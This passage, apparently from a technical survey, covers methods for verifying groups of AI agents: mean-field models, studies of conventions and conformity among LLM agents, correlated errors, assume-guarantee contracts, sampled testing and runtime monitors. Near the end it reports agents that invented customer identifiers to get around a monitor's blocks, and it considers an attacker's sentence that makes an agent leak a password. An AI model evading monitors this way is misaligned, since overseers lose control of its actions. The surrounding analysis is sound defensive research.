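For a particular n, we can estimate how far the group strays. When x is near 0.5, about n/2 agents pick up the habit each hour and n/2 drop it. Each of these n events moves x up or down by 1/n and so adds 1/n² to its variance, for a total of 1/n per hour. Under the equation, a small deviation from 0.5 shrinks at a rate equal to its size, so the variance v shrinks at rate 2v. The two effects balance when v = 1/(2n), which gives a standard deviation of 1/√(2n).

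The standard deviation of the fraction of agents with the habit is 0.07 for 100 agents and 0.007 for 10,000, so making the fluctuations ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many agents. In a group of 100, fewer than 40 agents have the habit about a tenth of the time. In a group of 10,000, the fraction practically never falls below 0.4, which is 14 standard deviations from the average.

### Fluid model checking

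Even when the population as a whole is predictable, each agent still acts at random. Bortolussi and Hillston's fluid model checking verifies properties of a single agent. One agent hardly affects the fractions in a large group, so the checker can first solve the equation for x over time. It then treats the agent as a small separate model whose rates change with x. In the example, this model has two local states, and the agent picks up the habit at rate 2x and drops it at rate 1.

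We might want to check that an agent without the habit picks it up within three hours with probability at least 0.75. If 10% of the group has the habit at the start, the probability is 0.79, so the property holds. Once half the group has it, the probability is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the property would be false at the start and true a few hours later. Other properties may refer to a property like this, so the checker has to work out when it changes from false to true.

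The method can also follow two or three agents at once, since in the limit any fixed number of agents behave independently. Properties of the whole group, such as whether at least 40% have the habit after five hours, follow directly from the equation. The method handles only properties with a deadline, like "within three hours", because Kurtz's theorem covers only runs of finite length.

Bortolussi and Hillston tested the approximation on clients that send requests to servers, with four local states for each kind of agent. A system of 100 clients and 50 servers has about 4.1 billion joint states, even if the checker only counts how many agents are in each local state. The mean-field version has eight equations and a four-state model of one client. It closely matched simulations of the full system, even with 15 agents in total.

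Later work extended the method. *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2015) added rewards, which can represent costs that an agent accumulates. *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (2013) handles agents that all move at each tick of a clock and explores only the states needed to check the property.

None of this proves anything about a group of exactly 150 agents. *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (2007) derives explicit limits on the probability that the system strays from the equation's solution by more than a given distance. However, the known error bounds depend on the length of the run, and Bortolussi and Hillston describe them as very loose. In practice, an engineer would compare the approximation with simulated runs at the intended size.

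### Behaviours that die out

According to the equation, the habit lasts forever. In any finite group it eventually disappears, because there is always a small chance that all the agents who have it drop it before anyone copies it, and then nobody is left to copy it from.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases that people can catch again after recovering. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) finds that the average time until such a disease dies out grows exponentially with population size if each case initially causes more than one other. The table gives the average times until the habit dies out when half the agents start with it.

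| Agents | Approximate standard deviation of x | Average time until the habit dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 13 hours |
| 20 | 0.16 | 3 days |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 0.07 | 15,000 years |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | over 10⁸⁰⁰ years |

For 100 agents the error is negligible in practice, but for ten agents the equation is wrong within a day. *Stochastic Time to Extinction of an SIQS Epidemic Model with Quiescence* (2025) shows that once the population has settled, the time to extinction follows an exponential distribution, so a habit that has already lasted a long time is just as likely to die out in the next hour as it was before.

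The equation can also fail in a huge population if the habit starts with a single agent. With probability 1/3, that agent drops the habit before anyone copies it, and even if someone does copy it, both may drop it soon after. Altogether, the habit dies out early half the time, however large the group is. But if we start the equation at x = 1/n, its solution always grows to 0.5. An engineer who wants to know whether a fault in one agent will spread should therefore calculate the early phase exactly.

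### Errors that grow with time

The habit equation corrects small deviations near x = 0.5, but other systems amplify them. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) studied how fast the resulting error can grow in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* In mean-field reinforcement learning, a program uses the approximation to find a strategy that is best for each agent when all the others follow it too. Yardim and colleagues measured how much an agent in a real group of n could gain by abandoning that strategy.

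They proved an upper bound on this gain that is proportional to 1/√n. The bound also depends on the number of steps and on how much one step can magnify a difference between two populations. If steps never magnify differences, the bound grows moderately with the number of steps. Otherwise it can grow exponentially.

A counterexample with six local states shows that this exponential growth can happen. The agents start in two equal camps, left and right, and every second step they tend to move to whichever side is fuller. Under the mean-field equation, the camps stay equal forever. In a real group, chance makes one side slightly fuller at the start, by a fraction of about 1/√n, and the imbalance then grows about fivefold every two steps. It becomes large after roughly six steps with 10,000 agents and nine steps with a million, and soon everyone is on the same side. For the approximation to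 stay useful in this example, the number of agents must grow roughly as 2 to the power of the number of steps, so 30 steps would take about a billion agents.

### Violations too small to see

If two of 10,000 agents hold the same lock, the fraction of agents holding it is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. That is a difference of one agent, while ordinary fluctuations in the habit example are about 70 agents either way. Both fractions tend to zero as n grows, so the mean-field equations can't be used to tell whether a lock works.

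Calculating a probability for one agent doesn't solve this. Suppose fluid model checking gives a probability of 0.0001 that a particular agent leaks a password on a given day. In a group of 10,000, on average, about one agent would leak a password each day. The approximation's error may also be as large as the probability. For safety properties that one or two agents can violate, an engineer needs one of the exact methods.

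### Shared shocks

Fluctuations shrink in large groups because the agents' separate random choices mostly cancel out. An event that affects everyone at once, such as an outage of a shared server, does not cancel out. Suppose each agent errs with probability p, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the fraction that err is then

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to show that adding agents doesn't always make a majority vote more reliable. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows, but otherwise it approaches p(1 − p)ρ. With p = 0.5 and 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is 0.005. With a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 0.16, and increasing the number of agents to a million would not reduce it noticeably.

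An engineer who knows what the shock is can add it to the model as a state that all agents share. Solving the equations once with the outage and once without it gives two predictions, each with its own probability. These predictions don't account for shocks that nobody thought of.

### Smaller and more varied groups

Including the variance corrects some of the error. The habit equation contains x², and the average of x² is larger than the square of the average by the variance, which is 1/(2n) here. This correction lowers the predicted average from 0.5 to about 0.5 − 1/n. For 50 agents, it gives 0.48, compared with an exact average of 0.477 while the habit survives.

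Nicolas Gast and colleagues developed this idea into the refined mean-field approximation, which adds a term proportional to 1/n to each predicted average. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) applies it to agents that move at the same time. Its result on long-run behaviour requires the equations to have a single attractor, a state or set of states that the system approaches from every starting point. The habit equation doesn't quite satisfy this condition, because a group that starts at x = 0 stays there.

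The refined method also works when every agent is different. In *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems*, Allmeier and Gast (2021) give each agent its own equations for the probability that it is in each local state. They prove that the error in these probabilities is proportional to 1/n, or 1/n² with the correction. Both errors are smaller than the 1/√n fluctuations of a single run, which largely cancel in an average. In tests on data caches and on servers of different speeds, the corrected version with about 30 agents tended to be more accurate than any simulation of reasonable length.

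This avoids much of the extra computation that symmetry reduction needs when agents differ. In the earlier example of 100 agents that all differ, with ten local states each, the basic method needs only 1,000 equations, and the refined method needs on the order of a million.

The mean-field approximation requires that any particular pair of agents interact at a rate of about 1/n or less, where n is the number of agents, so that no single agent has much effect on any other. A coordinator that regularly exchanges messages with every worker breaks this condition. In that case, the engineer can model the coordinator exactly and use averages only for the workers.

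When agents fall into a few types, each type can have its own set of fractions, but the averages are reliable only if every type has many members. Large networks in which each agent has many contacts can be modelled with a graphon, a function that gives the probability of a connection between agents at any two positions. Each position has its own fraction x, and agents respond to the average over the positions they connect to. The approximation requires the number of contacts per agent to grow with n. In a sparse network, chance events among a few neighbours don't average out, and researchers often group agents by their number of contacts instead.

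### Conventions among AI agents

To apply mean-field approximation to AI agents, an engineer needs the probability of each action an agent might take, whereas the exact methods could allow any choice by the language model. Several experiments have measured these probabilities in simple games.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four language models, the whole group agreed on one letter within 15 rounds of 24 games each. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

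The groups' agreement is not very surprising because, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, the game rewards matching, and such rewards are known to produce conventions. The more useful finding is that, in a version with only the letters Q and M, the groups settled on M more often even though agents with no memory showed no significant preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents reacted to past games. Agents using Llama 3.1 that had failed to match twice, first with M and then with Q, chose M next 85% of the time. When they had failed first with Q and then with M, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a fresh agent would not have revealed this bias, because it appears only when agents have memories of interacting with the group. A mean-field model must therefore include the agent's response in every local state that can occur.

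The experiments also included agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and the letter. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, so it is a single agent, whose effect would easily be lost in a model based on fractions.

### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) turned this game into a mean-field model. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent has 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers read the probability of each word from the language model. They could then simulate large groups without running the language model again. As a check, they compared the stored probabilities with actual answers for 64 memories. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, about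 as many as chance would produce.

A group of 24 such agents has up to about 10⁷⁵ joint states, whereas the mean-field model has 1,365 equations, one for the fraction of agents with each possible memory. For most combinations of language model and word pair, the equations predict that a large group always agrees on the same word. In the simulations, small groups sometimes agreed on the other word, but groups above a certain size did not.

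That size was two agents for Llama 3.1 with the words "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for the language model Qwen with the words "Black" and "White". In small groups, a few early games can decide the outcome by chance. If both words are stable conventions, a larger group still starts on the side of one of them, but random deviations become too small to move it to the other. These deviations are of order 1/√n, which is about 0.2 for 24 agents and 0.01 for 10,000.

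With one word pair, single Llama agents favoured one word, while groups of six or more favoured the other. The mean-field equations also correctly predicted two cases in which large Llama groups never agreed, because neither convention was stable. The equations worked well for large groups, but for some word pairs they would give misleading predictions for groups of 16 or 24 agents, which are common in practice. Tests on 24 agents could also give misleading results for a system of 10,000.

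Kurtz's theorem covers only a fixed run length, which also matters here. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that agreement in the classic naming game takes about n^(3/2) games. Each agent therefore plays about √n games, which exceeds any fixed run length for large n.

### Groups with two stable outcomes

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's opinion and chose again. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if all agents support the second opinion to 1 if all support the first. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the measured responses fitted the same formula. The probability of choosing the first opinion was

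½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

In the mean-field limit, the group's average opinion m settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h is their own bias, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is weak enough, the equation has two stable solutions, so a group can stay stuck on the opinion its members would not choose from a balanced start. For β = 2, this happens when h is between about −0.27 and 0.27.

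More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this region for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of the agents supporting the disfavoured opinion. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups kept that opinion from those for which they returned to the favoured one.

They also added agents that never changed their minds, and later removed them. For one politically contested pair, 35 of these agents permanently switched a group of 50. For renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 had no lasting effect.

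These results make Kurtz's theorem harder to apply, because it assumes that an agent's response to given fractions settles to a fixed rule as n grows. De Marzo and colleagues measured responses in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the bias tended to weaken in larger groups, perhaps because a longer list of opinions outweighs it. Rewording the prompt also shifted β and h. An engineer should therefore measure the response with the actual prompt and at roughly the intended group size, or at several sizes to see whether the response has levelled off.

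*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result for a different model, which tracks the fractions of agents that are correct, uncertain or hallucinating. Under certain conditions, its equations have only one stable outcome, so the long-run fractions don't depend on how the group starts. Whether those conditions hold depends on the particular agents, and the opinion experiments show that we can't assume they do.

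Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether groups respond smoothly to incentives. Twenty agents using Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions. One payment attracted them to position 12 and another to position 0. A mean-field law predicted that their average position would change gradually with the two payments if the agents stayed spread out. In all 72 runs, they clustered instead. They moved to position 0 when its payment exceeded the highest payment elsewhere, and near that threshold the same settings could lead to either outcome. This result counts against smooth laws but not against mean-field equations in general, which can also have two stable solutions. But with only 20 agents, chance can determine which one a run reaches.

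### Agents in a network

In the habit example, only the fraction of agents with the habit matters. Baumann and Starnini (2026) found in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that real AI agents also respond to how many contacts the fraction is taken over. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. When 2 of 10 had, an agent shared the post with probability at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

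Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities with 200 queries for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. They then used a mean-field theory that groups agents by number of contacts, and compared its predictions with networks of 1,000 AI agents. The theory predicted how far the posts spread and how many initial sharers it took to start a large cascade. When they ignored the number of contacts, the predictions failed, with larger errors in networks where that number varied more.

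These agents had no memory and received only the post and the two numbers, so the researchers could measure everything that affected a decision. Working AI agents read far more, so the fractions would have to cover every relevant difference in what the agents have read, and there may be more such differences than agents.

### Do copies of one model err together?

Copies of a language model share their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that shared errors among agents with the same model and prompt can outweigh the benefit of combining their answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. It also gives a formula in which n agents with correlation ρ count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. At a correlation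 of 0.53, ten copies count as 1.7 independent agents, and a million copies count as 1.9.

Mean-field approximation may still work for copies of one model, depending on where the correlation between their answers comes from. When two copies answer the same question separately, their random draws are independent. The correlation arises because some questions are harder than others, and a hard question is hard for every copy.

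Suppose each copy errs with probability 0.9 on a fifth of tasks and 0.1 on the rest. The average error rate is 26%, and the correlation between two copies' errors across all tasks is 0.53. But on a given task the copies err independently, so when there are many copies, the fraction that errs is close to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the task. Kurtz's condition therefore holds for each task separately.

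The mean-field approximation fails if the engineer averages over tasks before solving the equations. A majority of 101 copies of an agent that errs 26% of the time is wrong on one task in five, whereas a majority of 101 independent agents with the same error rate would be wrong about once in eight million tasks. The difficulty of a task affects all the copies at once, so the equations have to be solved separately for easy and hard tasks. The same applies to a misleading document that all the agents read, or to an update to the language model they share.

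Using different language models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that errors are more strongly correlated between more capable models. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of language models had similar biases, especially if they came from the same family.

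Measuring the correlations improves predictions. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models. They estimated the correlations on half of the questions and predicted the losses from committee decisions on the other half. Their predictions had an R² of 0.967, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.840 when they assumed independence.

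With a fixed testing budget, an engineer therefore learns more about group failures by running a few copies on each of several hundred tasks than by running 1,000 copies on one. Testing many tasks shows how much the error rate varies between them, which determines how often a large group fails together. The 1,000 copies would give a precise error rate for their one task but almost no information about any other.

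## Decomposing the system, sampling runs and monitoring

The methods described so far help little with some systems. Suppose ten AI agents have different tools and permissions, so symmetry reduction merges almost no states. They constantly use the same files, so few of their steps are independent, and ten agents are too few for averages to be reliable. If each agent has 120 local states, as in *AgentVerify*, the group can have up to 6 × 10²⁰ joint states. An engineer can still verify the agents one at a time, estimate from a sample of runs how often the group fails, or check each run as it happens.

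### Verifying one agent at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the system into two parts, M₁ and M₂, each containing one or more agents. The engineer writes down what M₁ needs from M₂ as an assumption, A. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies the property P. The basic rule derives the third line below from the first two:

```
1.  ⟨A⟩    M₁         ⟨P⟩
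2.  ⟨true⟩ M₂         ⟨A⟩
-------------------------
    ⟨true⟩ M₁ and M₂  ⟨P⟩
```

In words, if M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A whatever its surroundings do, then the two parts together satisfy P. The rule is sound because M₂ makes A true in the combined system, and M₁ needs only A to ensure P. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that the rule is also complete, meaning that a suitable assumption exists whenever the combined system satisfies P. The proof uses M₂ itself as the assumption. This would save no work in practice, because the first check would then search the whole system. The engineer therefore needs an A that is much simpler than M₂.

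For the lock example, let M₁ be agent 1 together with the lock, let M₂ be agent 2, and let P be mutual exclusion. It makes no difference to agent 1 whether agent 2 is idle or waiting, so the assumption can ignore that distinction:

> Agent 2 takes the lock only when it is free, works only while it holds the lock, and never releases a lock that another agent holds.

The first check searches the joint states of agent 1, the lock and a two-state stand-in for agent 2 that is either working or not. Five joint states are reachable instead of eight, and none has both agents working. The second check examines agent 2 alone while the lock changes arbitrarily. Agent 2's rules satisfy A, so mutual exclusion holds.

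The faulty lock fails the second check. The agent finds the lock free, the lock then becomes held, and the agent takes it anyway. Earlier, finding this fault required two agents and a particular order of steps. Here one agent is enough, because the check lets the surroundings do anything between the agent's steps.

With n agents, the engineer can check each one against its own copy of A and then search a system made up of the lock and n two-state stand-ins. That system has n + 1 joint states, since either the lock is free or one of the n agents holds it. For 100 agents this is 101 joint states, compared with 6.5 × 10³¹. The agents may differ in any way that A doesn't specify, and an engineer who replaces one has to check only the replacement.

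An assumption can be far simpler than the agent it describes. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. If the process that lowers a does so in two steps, copying b and then subtracting the copy, the only assumption needed about the other process is that b doesn't change while a is larger. Khan's booking agent similarly relies on the travel date staying the same while it prepares the booking. Writing this down as an assumption exposes the fault, because nothing stops the user from changing the date.

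### When the assumptions form a circle

Agent 2 satisfied A without assuming anything about agent 1, but agents often depend on each other. Abadi and Lamport show that reasoning about such dependencies can go wrong, though it works in the following example. Two processes hold the numbers c and d, both initially 0. The first repeatedly copies d into c, and the second copies c into d. The first can guarantee that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second can guarantee that d is always 0 if c is always 0. We can correctly conclude that both numbers stay at 0.

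The first process can also guarantee that c eventually equals 1 if d eventually equals 1, and the second can guarantee the reverse. By the same reasoning, both numbers would eventually equal 1, which is false. Two AI reviewers could fail in this way if each has instructions to approve a change once the other has, because each would follow its instructions without ever approving anything.

The first argument works because "always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular step. For a number to stop being 0, one process would have to violate its guarantee first, while the other process's guarantee still held. This reasoning doesn't apply to reaching 1, because a failure to reach 1 doesn't happen at any particular step, so neither process is the first to violate its guarantee.

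To make circular reasoning sound for safety properties, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. A plain "if A, then G" is too weak because, as they point out, it lets a system break its guarantee G first, as long as its surroundings break the assumption A later. For example, an agent that deployed an unapproved change would still satisfy the specification if a reviewer's later mistake broke the assumption.

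For liveness properties, the simplest remedy is to remove the circular dependence. If one reviewer promises a verdict without waiting for the other, the other's promise can safely depend on it. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe mutual dependence between assumptions and guarantees as a known source of unsoundness, so anyone checking such a proof should trace which promises depend on which.

### Learning assumptions automatically

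Finding a good assumption by hand is difficult. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, automated the search with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions. A model checker supplies the answers:

1. L* asks whether particular sequences of actions by M₂ could lead M₁ to violate P, and proposes an assumption that fits the answers.
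2. The checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under this assumption. If not, the assumption permits too much, and L* uses the counterexample to tighten it.
3. Otherwise, the checker tests whether M₂ satisfies the assumption. If it does, P holds for the whole system.
4. If M₂ can do something that the assumption forbids, the checker tries that sequence with M₁. If the result violates P, the system has a real fault. If not, the assumption was too strict, and L* loosens it and tries again.

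For finite models this process always ends, at the latest when L* reaches the weakest assumption. That assumption permits every environment behavior under which M₁ satisfies the property, so it is enough to decide whether the whole system satisfies it.

Splitting a system doesn't always reduce the computation needed to check it. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every way of dividing a set of example systems in two, and report that assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than an ordinary search in only a few cases. In those cases, the systems were only a few sizes larger.

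Later experiments on robots in a factory show a similar pattern. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, verified that the robots could deliver a package without any of them running out of energy. They guessed that the first robot could make the delivery alone, so the others only had to preserve their own energy. In one configuration with three robots, the check of the full model ran out of memory, while the divided check finished in under a minute. With four robots, even the divided check timed out. In a second experiment, where robots worked in pairs, the full check ran out of memory at four robots, while the divided check handled six but not eight.

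Some goals can't be divided among individuals. Mikulski and colleagues describe two trains that can work together to ensure both keep passing through a shared tunnel. Neither train can ensure its own passage alone, because it might wait forever while the other uses the tunnel. The engineer then has to verify the two trains as a group, which brings back some of the joint states.

Assume-guarantee reasoning moves much of the work from searching joint states to writing contracts that state each agent's assumptions and guarantees. Language models are not yet reliable at writing such formal statements. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated plain-English planning tasks into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were almost always valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a separate test with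 temporal logic, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when a person could clarify the requirement. An engineer who uses a language model to draft contracts still has to check that they have the intended meaning.

Contracts between AI agents must also use guarantees that an engineer can establish. An engineer can guarantee that a reviewer agent never edits the code by giving it no editing tool, but nobody can prove that a language model will approve only correct code. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between AI agents as an open research problem.

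### Good agents in a bad group

Even if each agent follows its own instructions, the group may lack a property that none of those instructions mention. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The manager divided the task into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another.

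One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which at $4,000 each would cost $108,000 and exceed the $100,000 budget. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

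Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, but programs written by teams using it caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs it wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for the other two models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So an engineer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

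Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

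Peer review among the programmers did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer with authority to change any file. In assume-guarantee terms, the programmers had contracts for their own parts, but nobody had checked that these contracts together implied the safety goal.

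In that study, all the agents worked towards the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person while sharing a limited resource. The paper compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four environments. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could communicate.

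| Environment | What the score measures | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | value of completed jobs, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with information spread over several calls | urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

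In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that completed it had been sent the request. But in only 47–67% of those runs was the message in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking.

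This is another case of an agent acting on old information, and a simple software rule helped. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Giving one agent sole control of checkout made almost no difference.

Teams don't always do worse. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But these instructions addressed failures the researchers had already seen, and a new system may fail in other ways.

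### Estimating failure rates from sampled runs

Both studies ran their teams repeatedly and averaged the results. Statistical model checking does this with a stated margin of error. An engineer runs the system N times, independently, and checks the property on each run. The fraction of runs that satisfy it is an estimate of the true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this below δ, the engineer needs

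N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the formula gives 18,445 runs. It doesn't include the number of agents or joint states, so the same number of runs is enough for two agents or two million. The costs in the table assume $0.19 per run, which is what Xia and colleagues paid for a small group using a cheap language model.

| Largest error, with 95% confidence | Runs | Cost |
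|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | $35 |
| 0.05 | 738 | $140 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | $3,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | $350,000 |

Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. By the same inequality, the difference between two averages of 30 runs is accurate to within about 35 percentage points. The 59-point gap on the sepsis task is well above that margin, unlike the 3-point gap on the news task. Methods that use the measured spread of the results usually give narrower margins.

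Like mean-field approximation, sampling requires every choice to have a probability, so the engineer must either run the real agents or measure how often they choose each action. Each run must also end, so sampling can check a liveness property only if the property has a deadline.

#### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large to measure the rate of a failure that happens once in a million runs. A sample of 18,445 runs has a 98% chance of containing no such failure. If the failure rate is q, the probability of N runs without a failure is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/q. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an engineer therefore needs about three million runs without a failure. At $0.19 each, they would cost about $570,000.

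Many groups of AI agents take much more computation to run. Paliskara and colleagues report that a team using Opus 5 processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, when it ran 74 of their scenarios once each. That is an average of 46 million tokens per run, so 18,445 runs would take about 850 billion tokens and three million runs about 140 trillion.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages can require fewer runs. Suppose two agents both find the lock free in one run in a thousand, and both go on to work in one in a thousand of those situations. The engineer can save the situations from the first stage and start many new runs from them. Estimating two probabilities of one in a thousand takes far fewer runs than estimating one in a million directly. For AI agents, this requires software that can restore every agent's context and files.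 The method helps only with failures whose early stages the engineer can recognise.

#### Inputs that change or come from an attacker

The margin of error applies only to the kind of runs the engineer sampled. If users start giving the agents different tasks, or a company updates the language model, the old estimate may no longer be valid. The runs must also be independent samples of the tasks that matter, not repeats of a single task.

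An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing inputs deliberately. Suppose a particular sentence in a document always makes an agent reveal a password, and one document in a billion contains that sentence by chance. Three million sampled runs would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers the sentence can cause the failure every time. An exhaustive search of a model with free choice covers this case if the model includes the action of revealing the password.

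### Monitoring the run that actually happens

Runtime monitoring checks the run in progress, so it doesn't depend on predicting the inputs. A monitor is a program that reads events, such as tool calls and messages, and keeps track of whatever the property depends on. For "no deployment before approval", it needs to store only whether an approval has occurred. If an agent tries to deploy before approval, the monitor can block the call. The monitor in TraceFix similarly rejects messages that the protocol doesn't allow.

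A monitor checks only the order of events that actually occurs, so a run without alarms proves nothing about the next one. Monitors also can't detect violations of liveness properties. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless consider monitoring the most mature approach for AI agents.

#### Violations that no single agent's monitor can see

Suppose two agents use the faulty lock, and each has its own monitor, which reads only that agent's log. Each log records that its agent found the lock free, took it, worked and released it. Either log could have come from a safe run, so neither monitor can detect that both agents were working at once. A monitor can detect the violation only if it receives both agents' events and their order.

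Such a monitor can be simple. For mutual exclusion, it only has to store which agent holds the lock, however many agents there are. But every relevant action has to pass through it, and the agents may have to wait for its response.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a check between agents in this way. Their software tests each negotiation message against the rules before the other agent receives it. In trials with two language models, the check made the outcomes less variable. All 30 negotiations in a condition succeeded under the structured protocol, although 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

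In a separate auction experiment, the rules made it best for each agent to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. One language model always did so, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials. A monitor that checks only messages can't tell the two kinds of bid apart, because both are valid messages. It also needs information about how much the agent values the item.

#### Overheads and side effects

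Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that enforce rules on AI agents. Only AgentSpec had a measured overhead, which was milliseconds per rule. None of the studies they reviewed reported how much monitoring slowed a whole task. They also note that nobody had evaluated AgentSpec or another monitor, ProbGuard, with more than one agent, so the millisecond figure doesn't show how long a group of agents would wait for a shared monitor.

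Blocking an unsafe action may not lead to a safe result. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and safely, partly because the agents invented customer identifiers to get around the blocks. The study used two fairly small language models, and nobody has repeated it. Agent-C makes the language model generate a permitted action instead of just blocking a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

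ProbGuard is designed to warn of violations before they happen. It uses recorded runs to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and raises an alarm when the probability becomes too high. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. Like other estimates based on samples, its probabilities may not apply to situations unlike those in the recorded runs.

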